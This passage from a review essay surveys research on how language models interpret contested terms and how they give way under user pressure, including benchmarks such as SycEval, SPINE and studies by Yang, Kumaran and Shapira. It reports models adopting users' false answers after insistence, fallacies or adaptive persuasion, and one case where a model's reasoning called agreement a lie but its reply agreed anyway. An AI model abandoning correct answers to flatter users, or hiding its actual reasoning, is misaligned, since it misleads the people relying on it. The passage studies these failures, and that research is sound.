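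The third level concerns shared language. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic", its interpretation becomes part of the dataset and carries over into later studies. A word may lose its other meanings if all models interpret it the same way, and people may misunderstand each other if models interpret it differently for different groups. Precision can also break up an alliance, since a slogan like "we are the 99%" unites people with different grievances partly because it is vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also worry that people who rely on models will become less able to tolerate ambiguity, but they support this mainly by analogy with studies of search engines and satellite navigation.

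This taxonomy treats both agreement and disagreement between models as potential harms, so it is hard to say what result would count against it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues answer that the underlying problem is the same in both cases, because nobody can see or contest the choice of interpretation. Researchers can therefore test more specifically whether users are told that a system has chosen an interpretation and whether they can change it.

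### Constitutions, automated judges and courts

The first case study concerns models that assess their own replies against written principles, a method Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. In a study by He and colleagues, a panel of models applied such principles to the same scenarios and disagreed in 85% of them about what would benefit humanity. He and colleagues treat this disagreement as inconsistency to reduce, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues see a question on which reasonable people differ. Repeating the test with each model would help to distinguish these explanations, because if a model often contradicts itself, much of the disagreement is noise.

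The second concerns models that grade text against a set of criteria. OpenAI used one to detect political bias in ChatGPT's answers, with criteria that refer to "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints". People from different political traditions understand these terms differently, so the grader has to apply one interpretation to produce a score. More detailed definitions would help with terms that have several meanings, but some answers would still be borderline.

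In the third, an American judge, Kevin Newsom, consulted ChatGPT in an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He got the answer that it could, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Critics usually object that models are unreliable, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that even a reliable model would be unsuitable if the word has no single correct meaning. Their argument is strongest when a judge has to choose between meanings and defend the choice. If the legal question is how most people use the word, it may have a factual answer, and a model could help by estimating how usage is divided, which a bare "yes" would hide.

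### When a model has to choose

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful, and see this as a problem only when it leads to one of the harms they describe. A platform cannot debate every post, but it can save debate for posts where the meaning of its policy is in doubt. They describe a system, presented by Dave Wilner, in which a model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy, who can decide the case and clarify the wording.

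This procedure catches cases where the model's verdict depends on phrasing, but it can miss contested cases where the verdict stays the same. A model that has learned one narrow idea of hate speech may give the same verdict on every paraphrase of a post, even though the platform's users are deeply divided over it. Finding those cases would require asking people with different views to judge a sample of the posts on which the model's verdict never changes.

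## Giving way when a user insists

An assistant that has correctly named Aileen Quinn as Annie in the 1982 film may still change its answer when the user objects. Researchers usually test for this by asking a question with a known answer, recording the model's reply, objecting without evidence, and counting how often the reply changes.

In 2023, Perez and colleagues used tests written by language models to show that assistants lean toward the views a user expresses. In the FlipFlop experiment of the same year, models asked only "are you sure?" changed 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks, according to Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. Later tests applied more pressure. SycEval (2025) escalates from plain contradiction to claimed expertise, an invented justification and a fake citation. SYCON-Bench (2025) counts how many rounds of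 objection a model withstands.

### When changing the answer is right

A user's objection can also lead a model to correct a mistake. SycEval reports changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately, but includes both in its overall sycophancy rate. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this rate counts a model as sycophantic for fixing an error after a valid challenge.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measures a cave rate, the share of right answers that a model abandons, and a correction rate, the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Together they give the effect of an objection on accuracy:

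change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × correction rate) − (share right at first × cave rate).

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 66.0% of a set of exam questions correctly. The user then said that the answer didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure. The model abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points (0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6), even though the objection contained no information about the question.

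Objecting helped only because the model had enough tokens to reason. When Lee cut replies off after 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected just 12.3% of its errors and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Tests that allow only short replies can therefore make objections look more harmful than they are. SycEval's objections include a demand for a concise response, which may have this effect. Lee tested only four open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters.

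The wording of an objection also matters, and a difference in wording can be enough to make two benchmarks disagree about the same model. SycEval found more sycophancy on mathematics questions when the user objected before the model had answered than afterwards. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, at the two mildest levels, only the early objection names an answer. "I think you are wrong" leaves the model to find an alternative, while "I think the answer is Alicia Morton" supplies one. When they added a named answer to the late objection, the share of replies that matched the user's answer rose by 14 to 49 points, depending on the model and the task. Some of that rise is almost automatic, because a reply is unlikely to match an answer that nobody has mentioned. But once both objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of five comparisons.

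A model can also pass every test of this kind by never changing its answer. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) addresses this by adding conditions where a passage supports a new answer. A model that keeps its old answer despite the passage counts as stubborn, and one that adopts an answer only because the user asserts it counts as sycophantic.

### The cost of checking the user's answer

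The largest recent study, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), examined the conditions under which models give way. It tested eight models from eight developers on 200 questions, with the models' separate reasoning stage switched off. In each four-turn conversation, the user first asked the question without suggesting an answer, then pushed the same answer three times, more directly each time, beginning with "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X".

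They ran every question under 13 conditions. One was plain repetition, and the other twelve put a sentence or two in front of the same words. The added text was a logical fallacy in eight conditions, such as claimed expertise or a false statement that the model had already agreed, and an expression of feeling in four. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the replies. On 120 replies where the two models agreed, the majority of three human annotators gave the same label 118 times.

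The main measure is adoption, the share of conversations that end with the model endorsing the answer the user pushed. It excludes conversations in which the model endorsed that answer before any pressure.

Yang and colleagues expected adoption of a user's answer to depend on how hard the answer is to check. For logic puzzles, they define verification cost as the size of the smallest set of clues that cannot all be true if the user's answer is right. In a small example puzzle, Ana, Ben and Cleo live in a row of three houses, and each has a different pet: a cat, a dog or a fish.

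1. Ben has the fish.
2. The cat lives in the middle house.
3. Ana lives immediately to the left of Ben.

Ben can't live in the middle house, because he has the fish, and he can't live in the first, because Ana is on his left. He must live in the third. So Ana lives in the middle house with the cat, and Cleo lives in the first with the dog.

If the user insists that Ben has the dog, clue 1 alone refutes the answer, so the verification cost is 1. If the user instead insists that Ana has the dog, the verification cost is 3, because refuting the answer takes all three clues. Ben has the fish (clue 1), so Cleo must have the cat and live in the middle (clue 2). Ana and Ben would then live at opposite ends, which clue 3 rules out. Any two of the clues leave the user's answer possible. Without clue 1, for example, Ana could live in the first house with the dog, Ben in the middle with the cat and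 Cleo in the third with the fish.

The study's 12 puzzles range from three houses and five clues to seven houses and 33 clues, and each has a shallow question and a deep one. Refuting the answer the user pushes takes one clue for the shallow question and 4, 8, 12 or 16 for the deep one. The table shows how often the eight models adopted the pushed answer. The figure for equations comes from adding up each model's results.

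| Kind of question | Example, with the pushed answer in brackets | Adoption, all models | Lowest and highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known facts | The capital of France (Lyon) | 1.3% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Shallow puzzles | One clue refutes the answer | 6.4% | 0.0–20.0% |
| Systems of equations | Four to eight unknowns (values slightly off) | 6.4% | 0.0–15.0% |
| Deep puzzles | 4 to 16 clues refute the answer | 29.7% | 10.5–57.8% |
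| Unknowable quantities | Stars in a particular galaxy (exactly 49 billion) | 8.0% | 0.0–35.6% |
| Contested policies | Abortion (legal in essentially all circumstances) | 13.1% | 0.4–51.4% |
| Personal choices | A warm bath or a slow walk tonight (the bath) | 77.0% | 38.6–99.5% |

Every model gave way more often on deep questions than on shallow ones about the same puzzles, by 7 to 43 percentage points. Adoption of the user's answer rose steeply with the number of clues needed to refute it, averaging 48.0% when that number was 12 or 16. Puzzle size may explain some of this rise, since the puzzles with harder-to-refute answers also have more houses and more clues.

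A deep question is harder to solve as well as to check, so the puzzles alone can't show which difficulty matters. The equations help to separate the two, because solving eight equations in eight unknowns takes a lot of work, but anyone can refute a wrong solution by putting its values into one equation. Adoption on the equations was as low as on the shallow puzzles. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems, yet ended up endorsing the user's solution in only 1.2% of conversations. This is good evidence that a model can resist a wrong answer without having the right one, as long as the wrong answer is easy to check.

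Despite this low final rate, GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the user's solution at some point in 27.6% of those conversations before dropping it. The gap was larger on deep puzzles, where it endorsed the user's solution at some point in 59.8% of conversations but at the end in 12.5%. For all eight models together, counting endorsement at any point raises adoption on deep puzzles from 29.7% to about 38%. When the models dropped the user's solution on questions with a known answer, they returned to the correct answer only 23% of the time and otherwise gave another answer or none.

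### Flips and deference

Yang and colleagues separated flips from deference by how often a model had solved the same puzzle correctly in the other twelve conditions, before the user applied any pressure. They counted a concession as a flip if the model had been right at least 80% of the time, and as deference if it had been right at most 20% of the time.

On deep puzzles, models flipped in 3.5% of conversations (11 of 310) and deferred in 35.5% (114 of 321). Claude Sonnet 5 flipped once in 80 conversations and deferred in 13 of 24. Yang and colleagues conclude that when models concede on hard questions, they are mostly deferring.

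Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The two groups contain 631 of the 1,042 deep-puzzle conversations and 125 of the 309 concessions. The other 184 concessions, about 60%, must come from puzzles that the model solved sometimes but not reliably. Models gave way in about 45% of the conversations about these puzzles, more often than on puzzles they couldn't solve at all, though the mix of models may differ between the groups. So models seldom abandon answers they can reliably reach, but most concessions involve puzzles outside both groups.

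Giving the right answer once did little to stop a model from giving way unless it usually solved the puzzle. When a model got a puzzle right that it usually got wrong, it gave way 38.6% of the time, compared with 34.7% when it had been wrong from the start. When it gave the right answer to a puzzle it usually solved, it gave way 3.0% of the time. A benchmark that asks each question once and keeps the ones the model gets right will therefore include lucky guesses, and if the model abandons one, the benchmark will count that as lost knowledge.

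If models defer because they can't check the answer, more reasoning should make them defer less. Yang and colleagues reran two of the models with reasoning set to maximum. Claude Sonnet 5 went from solving 69.9% of the deep puzzles to solving all of those it finished, and GPT-5.6 Luna went from 24.4% to 98.1%. Neither model adopted an answer the user pushed in any conversation about puzzles or equations. On deep puzzles, the rate had been 19.2% for Claude and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

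Missing results make the fall for Claude look larger than it was. At maximum reasoning, its replies to 14 questions ran past the length limit and produced no result. Most of these were the largest puzzles and systems of equations, where one would expect it to concede most. In the deep-puzzle conversations that it completed under both settings, its adoption fell by 7.8 points.

### Pressing for an answer that nobody has

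The questions about unknowable quantities are the most direct test of a general drift toward closure. Twelve asked about invented objects, such as the core of a planet that does not exist, and 13 asked about real objects that nobody has measured in the relevant way. The user supplied a precise figure and finally asked the model to confirm it plainly. If models have the pull toward any firm answer that Kruglanski describes in people, it should appear here if anywhere, because no known fact contradicts the user's figure and agreeing would end the argument.

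The models usually refused to accept the user's figure, giving way in an average of 8.0% of conversations. Gemini 3 Flash (35.6%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (24.6%) made more than nine in ten of the concessions. The other six models gave way in 0.7% of their combined conversations, and two of those six, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5, never did. This counts strongly against the idea that language models in general prefer a settled answer to an open question, though a few models could still have that tendency, or lack the training that holds it back in others.

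The result has two limits. Adoption counts only the user's figure, so it would miss a model that invented a different one. The questions also look unanswerable, since a claim of exactly 49 billion stars is more obviously suspect than a patient's history with a missing detail. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same contrast without any pressure.

Yang and colleagues attribute models' resistance on contested policies to training that teaches them to stay neutral. If so, some developers train for neutrality much more effectively than others. Grok 4.3 endorsed the position the user pushed in 0.4% of conversations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 51.4%. Both models rarely gave way on known facts, so a low rate of giving way on facts is a poor guide to how a model will behave on politics.

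The 77.0% endorsement rate on personal choices is the highest figure in the study, but it is also the weakest evidence of sycophancy. If someone can't decide between a bath and a walk, then keeps insisting on the bath, they have revealed a preference, and recommending the bath is sensible. Giving way is more doubtful when the choice affects someone else. In one question, the user was deciding whether to mute a draining friend for a week or tell her directly how they felt, and the user's insistence is poor evidence of how the friend would react. More reasoning had no consistent effect on these questions. It lowered Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement rate from 44.2% to 25.2% but left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90%.

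### Longer arguments with a user who adapts

In 84% of the conversations where a model ended up adopting the answer the user pushed, it first did so after the first push. Yang and colleagues infer that a model that withstands the first challenge usually keeps its answer to the end of the conversation. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found otherwise when the user pushed for longer and changed tactics.

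In their benchmark, a language model plays a user who is sure of something false. After each reply, it picks one of 24 tactics and writes a new one-sentence argument, until the model under test collapses or the conversation reaches 25 turns. Collapse means stating the false claim as a general truth in the model's own voice. Of the 200 opening questions, 100 rest on a false assumption, for instance that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. In the other 100, the user asks for advice based on a stereotype. The table shows how often the four commercial models collapsed.

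| Model | False assumption, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2–8% of questions where a model's first reply did not give the correct position. Even so, most of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses came after the fifth turn, so a shorter test would have missed them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) similarly found that all three models it tested gave way more often after several rounds of pressure than after one, on questions they had shown they could answer.

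Claude Sonnet 5 appears in both this study and the four-turn study. It adopted a false answer on 0.5% of Yang and colleagues' known facts, but collapsed on 42% of the false assumptions within five turns. Because the gap is already there at turn five, the number of turns can't explain it, but several other differences between the studies could.

Facts such as the capital of France are easy to recall with certainty. It is harder to be sure how traffic lights work, and harder still to rule out that some use weight. The false assumptions may therefore be harder to check than the facts, although nobody has measured this. If they are, that would fit Yang and colleagues' own account.

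An adaptive user also makes a large difference. When Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on the false assumptions, it collapsed within five turns on 50% of the questions against the full simulated user, 33% when that user had only four strategies, and 20% when the user followed SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts. Fixed scripts, which Yang and colleagues also used, therefore understate what a determined user can achieve. But 20% is well above the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash's 3.1% adoption rate on known facts, so the choice of questions probably matters too.

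The simulated user must also make a new argument each time. These arguments are meant to be fallacies, but a model that can't check a false claim about road engineering may treat it as evidence. Some of the collapses may therefore happen because the model believes misinformation, which is a different weakness from yielding to insistence.

However, the correct fact often still appeared in the reasoning that some models write before they reply. It appeared in 83% of the collapses on false assumptions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and in half of those for Claude Sonnet 5 where reasoning was available. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Such cases look more like flips than deference. But the fact's presence in the reasoning doesn't show how confident the model was in it,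 since the model may still have been weighing it.

The scoring also differs. With the simulated user, a single collapse ends the conversation, so the model has no chance to recover, whereas Yang and colleagues judge the final reply. This difference explains little of the gap on facts, where Claude Sonnet 5's adoption was 0.5% under either method. It could matter a great deal for a model like GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave way on most deep puzzles and then withdrew its agreement. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, while being one of the models tested. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88% of 100 sampled turns, which is enough to trust a gap of 40 points but not a ranking of models a few points apart.

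### Whether the kind of pressure matters

Yang and colleagues report that persuasive tactics add nothing to plain repetition. On average, models gave way 15.0% of the time with repetition alone, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional framing. In their statistical analysis, the kind of question was the strongest predictor of whether a model gave way, which model it was had much less predictive value, and the tactic had almost none.

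That ranking depends partly on what they chose to vary. Their questions range from the capital of France to whether to take a bath, while their tactics differ only in the opening words of otherwise identical messages. The averages also hide a nearly twofold difference between tactics. Claiming that everyone agrees with the user produced 17.4% adoption, while telling the model that it either agrees or doesn't care about helping produced 9.1%, so an ultimatum seems to make models more resistant.

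In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) varied the whole message and found much larger differences. They gave five models questions about images of clocks, diseased tissue, mathematical figures and people. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, this time with a user who asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways. A bare statement of the wrong answer changed the most answers, 57.9% on average. Claimed authority changed 45.1%, an appeal to what other people think 39.8%, a stated belief 30.2% and an expression of strong conviction 24.0%. The bare statement still changed the most answers when they reworded the messages, though the order of the weakest kinds was less certain.

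It seems odd that a user who claims to be certain should have less effect than one who just states the answer. One possible reason is that "I am certain" marks the answer as an opinion for the model to assess, while a bare statement reads like information supplied with the question. If so, the two studies disagree less than they appear to. All 13 of Yang and colleagues' conditions contain the same direct assertion of the wrong answer. If that assertion causes most of the effect, changing the sentence before it should make little difference, which is what they found.

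Islam and colleagues also found that models gave way most on the pathology images, and even more so in a second version of the test, in which the user objected after the model had answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning shifted toward the user's claim in 95.7% of those cases, up from 76.4% when the claim came with the question.

Many of these answers may have been guesses. The pathology questions had yes-or-no answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 94 of 150 right. A model that knew 38 of the answers and guessed the other 112 would do equally well on average, with 56 of its 94 right answers due to luck. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, since the model gave up 95.7% of its right answers and 56 of 94 is only about 60%. But it makes the pathology results poor evidence that models abandon what they can plainly see. Islam and colleagues also took answers that three other models had given up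 under all five kinds of pressure and supplied each model with its own original reasoning. This restored 79.2% of the mathematics answers but only 31.4% of the pathology answers, as one would expect if the pathology answers had little reasoning behind them.

In Tang and colleagues' longer conversations, the model's position weakened on 44.3% of the turns in which the simulated user made an emotional appeal, compared with 26.2% of all turns. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening, so emotional appeals could look effective even if they had no effect. Yang and colleagues assigned tactics in advance, which makes their comparison fairer, and found no general advantage for emotion. However, their users expressed a feeling in only one short sentence and never adapted it to what the model had written.

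Users can also challenge the grounds for holding any position. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026), users cite philosophers to argue that nothing can be known, that values have no basis, that the model's reasoning has no special authority, or that the model has no lasting self whose earlier commitments could bind it. Across 90 questions, the share of replies in which the model gave way ranged from 23.3% for Nemotron 3 Super to 86.7% for Ministral 8B.

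The paper's results offer little support for its claim that the four kinds of pressure are separable. Only DeepSeek V3.1 gave way at clearly different rates, on 77.3% of the challenges to its authority and 30–39% of the others. With eight tests, the chance of at least one result that striking by luck alone is about 5%. The scoring also defines capitulation broadly. Most of the replies it counts conceded only in part, and full reversals made up between 1.1% and 12.2% of the total. A model can count as having capitulated if it keeps its position but admits that a sceptical argument has some force, which is how many philosophers would reply.

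Au and Noronha followed the first challenge with a second one from another philosopher and asked four of the models whether they would revise their position. Nemotron had given way least often at first, but it moved further from its original position in 31.6% of cases. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small 3.1 had given way more often, but they moved back toward their original position in about half of cases. The automatic judge agreed only modestly with human readers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but differences this large suggest that how firmly a model holds its position at the first challenge is a poor predictor of how it will respond to the second.

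## Whether closure and agreement are one tendency

A model that confirms a user's false claim both settles a question and agrees with the user, so the reply alone doesn't show whether the model tends to settle questions, to agree with people, or both. Models can also settle a question without agreeing, as they did in Yuan and colleagues' study when they replaced a user's interpretation with another one.

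### Four cases that separate the hypotheses

The sycophancy hypothesis is that a model's answer moves toward whatever the user says, while the closure hypothesis is that it moves toward a settled answer regardless of what the user says. The two usually predict the same reply, because the user in an experiment usually insists on an answer. When the user insists on doubt instead, the sycophancy hypothesis predicts that the model will move toward doubt, and the closure hypothesis predicts that it will still move toward a settled answer.

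The table compares a settled question (who played Annie in the 1982 film) with an open one (who will play her in the next film, before anyone has cast the part).

| Question | What the user says | Sycophantic model | Model that prefers closure | Model that follows the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settled | "It was definitely Quinn." | Names Quinn | Names Quinn | Names Quinn |
| Settled | "Nobody can really say who it was." | Says it is uncertain | Names Quinn | Names Quinn |
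| Open | "It will be Wallis again." | Names Wallis | Names someone | Says nobody knows |
| Open | "Surely nobody can know yet." | Says nobody knows | Names someone | Says nobody knows |

When the user is certain, the two hypotheses predict much the same reply. Yang and colleagues' questions about unknowable quantities belong in the third row, so the models' usual refusal to give way on them is evidence against both hypotheses but does not help decide between them.

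A researcher needs both of the rows in which the user expresses doubt to separate the two tendencies. In the second row, a model that keeps naming Quinn may prefer closure, or it may just know the film. In the fourth, a model that declines to predict the next casting may be agreeing with the user, or it may be right. A sycophantic model goes wrong in the second row, and a model that prefers closure goes wrong in the fourth. A model with both tendencies should go wrong most often in the third row, where both lead to the same mistake. Each question also needs a version in which the user expresses no view, as a baseline.

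Challenges such as "are you sure?" resemble the second row, but they often make the model switch answers. A model that drops Quinn for Alicia Morton still has a settled answer. In Kruglanski's terms, either name would satisfy the urge to reach closure, and only the urge to keep it predicts that the model will stay with Quinn. Most of the experiments below made models choose between answers, so they can test whether a model keeps its answer but not whether it would rather leave the question open.

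### When a model can see its first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied why models can seem both stubborn and easily swayed. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Gemma answered about 76% of the questions correctly.

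A second message then gave the model advice and asked for a final answer. The researchers varied three things:

- The model's first answer was visible in the conversation, or "xx" stood in its place.
- The advice, supposedly from another language model, agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.
- The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, to 100%.

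This gave 36 combinations, and the researchers ran 2,000 questions through each. The adviser did not exist, so they could choose its answers freely.

A language model's only record of a conversation is the text it receives, so hiding the first answer removes it completely, which is impossible with a person. The researchers had also measured the model's confidence in its first answer from the probabilities it gave to the letters "a" and "b", rescaled to match its actual accuracy.

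Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. The table shows these rates by type of advice. The rate for blank advice with a hidden answer can be calculated from the others.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Blank | About 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | Near 0% | 0% |

Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. The bias shows most clearly with the blank advice, which gave Gemma no new information. Gemma was about 21 percentage points too confident in its first answer when it could see that answer, but its confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden.

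Chance explains part of the gap between 13.1% and 32.5%. A model that cannot see its first answer has to answer again, and because it chooses words partly at random, some second answers will differ anyway. The drop from 85.0% to 39.2% after disagreement is better evidence that seeing the answer makes the model resist advice.

Three further experiments tested other explanations. The first checked whether Gemma was merely copying the visible answer. Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, which it could always do. It changed 74.5% of the answers when the researchers had replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and 8.8% when its own answer was visible, so it was not copying blindly.

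The second experiment tested whether text in the conversation outweighs what a model learned in training. The researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the text. The bias remained. 17.2% of answers changed when the first answer was visible, and 33.2% changed when it was hidden.

In the third experiment, which is the most relevant to closure, the prompt said that the first answer came from a different model. Gemma now changed that answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). A general preference for settled answers should make Gemma less likely to change a visible answer, whoever gave it, so the result fits a tendency toward self-consistency better, as Kumaran and colleagues also conclude. A model could have learned this tendency without any concern for consistency, from text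 in which speakers seldom contradict what they have just said.

### How far advice should move an answer

People and models should both lose some confidence when a competent adviser disagrees. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much.

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer to a question with two options, and an adviser is right 70% of the time. Out of 100 such questions, the model is right on 80 and wrong on 20. The adviser will disagree on 24 of the 80, because it makes mistakes 30% of the time, and on 14 of the 20, because it is right about those. The model is therefore right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, and its confidence should fall to 0.63. When the adviser agrees, the model is right in 56 cases out of 62, so its confidence should rise to 0.90. With *p* for the model's confidence and *a* for the adviser's accuracy, the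 general formulas are:

confidence after disagreement = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

confidence after agreement = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

In this example, disagreement should lower confidence by 17 points and agreement should raise it by only 10. Reacting more strongly to disagreement is therefore partly rational, and only the part of the model's reaction that exceeds the benchmark is evidence of bias.

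When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the benchmark after disagreement, but only 1.095 times as far after agreement. When the first answer was visible, the ratio for disagreement was 2.0 after correcting for the choice-supportive bias. If the ratio of 2.58 applied to the example, the model's confidence would drop from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch even though its first answer was still more likely to be correct.

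The ratio isn't meaningful for an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose advice should change nothing. The confidence level at which the model stops switching is a clearer measure. Under the formula, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not until its confidence reached 0.77 against a 50% adviser, 0.92 against a 60% adviser and 0.96 against a 70% adviser. It therefore gave up answers there was good reason to keep, in response to advice no better than a coin toss.

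The benchmark assumes the model and the adviser make mistakes independently, but according to the prompt, both had trained on the same data. Shared mistakes would make the reaction in the example look even more excessive. If they were both right on 65 of 100 questions instead of 56, disagreement should lower the model's confidence only to 0.75.

Kumaran and colleagues found the same two biases in other models, although they could not measure the confidence of OpenAI's o1-preview.

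| Model | Changed after disagreement, answer hidden | Changed after disagreement, answer shown | Reaction to disagreement (benchmark = 1) | Reaction to agreement (benchmark = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured | Not measured |

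When a model can see its first answer, as in an ordinary chat, the two biases, stubbornness and giving way, push its confidence in opposite directions. After disagreement, Gemma 3 12B was still about 9 points too confident in that answer, Gemma 3 27B was about right, and GPT-4o was 25 points underconfident. One model can therefore have both biases, and a user sees only their net effect.

Kumaran and colleagues give three reasons why sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. They say that it would make a model overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, that the models changed their answers less when they were confident, and that seeing their own answer made them resist changing it. The first reason depends on how one defines sycophancy, and the second is compatible with a model that agrees mainly when it is unsure. The third is the strongest, because a tendency to agree wouldn't explain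 why seeing its own answer affects the model. The advice also came from another model, so following it would not have pleased a user, though a habit of agreeing with users could extend to other sources.

These results apply beyond latitudes. A statistical model of Gemma's behaviour, fitted to general-knowledge questions with four options, also predicted its behaviour on mathematics problems. It is less clear whether the results apply to ordinary conversations, where users rarely state how accurate they are and often give reasons. The latitude task has only two options, so a model that rejects one answer must accept the other and cannot say that nobody knows. Most of the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, whereas Yang and colleagues found that reasoning made two newer models much harder to sway on puzzles. One small DeepSeek model did not show the pattern, and changed its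 answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%).

### Yielding when an answer never varies

A model that is unsure has a good reason to consider a user's suggestion. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate this from agreement for its own sake. They asked six open models each question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 50 times, to see how much the answers varied. They measured the variation as entropy:

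*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of replies that gave each answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. If every reply is the same, the entropy is 0. An 80–20 split between two answers gives 0.72 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit.

The researchers then gave the model four of the original ten options. After it chose one, they offered a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to keep its answer or switch. The table shows how often models switched. "Constant" means the model had given the same answer every time in the first stage.

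| Subject | Average of seven models, constant | Average of seven models, varying | GPT-5.4, constant | GPT-5.4, varying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Models switched more often when their first answers had varied. The effect was largest for Llama 3.3 on economics, where switching rose from 7.0% to 77.2%. But uncertainty explains only a small part of overall switching, because excluding every question on which a model's answers varied lowers the average rate by two or three percentage points in each subject.

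Guo and colleagues call switching from a constant answer "pure sycophancy", but it may have other explanations. In the main experiment, the user said only "Consider this alternative option", so the model had no stated opinion to agree with. It may have treated the new option as a hint that its first answer was wrong. A constant answer can also be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake 100 times. Yang and colleagues excluded such mistakes from their test for flips and found a much lower rate (3.5%).

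The researchers also varied the wording. Models generally switched more when the user endorsed the new option, and more still when the user attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. They also switched more when they had found the suggested option plausible. We would expect much of this from a model that weighs evidence, though giving up an answer because of an expert's unexplained opinion can still be an overreaction.

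Guo and colleagues compare their two categories to social psychology's distinction between normative influence, where people conform to avoid conflict, and informational influence, where they conform because they think others know more. Entropy is a doubtful way to tell these apart in a model, because someone who is sure of an answer can still learn from an expert, and someone who is unsure can still agree just to be polite.

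### Agreeing with users and with other sources

If models agree in order to please the user, they should respond less to the same claim from someone else. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions the models answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option, and varied the claim's stated source.

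Models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user had some special influence. But experts, reference works and lookup tools had much more influence. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. They also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had a better track record.

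The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This counts against the idea that models work out whom to please in each conversation. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit of agreement, which could operate no matter who reads the answer. Both prompts also said that only correctness would affect the score, which gave the models less reason to please anyone.

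Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is an excessive form of a useful ability to revise an answer when new information arrives. Their comparison of two Claude models illustrates the trade-off. Half of the suggestions were correct, so following them was often right.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
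| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

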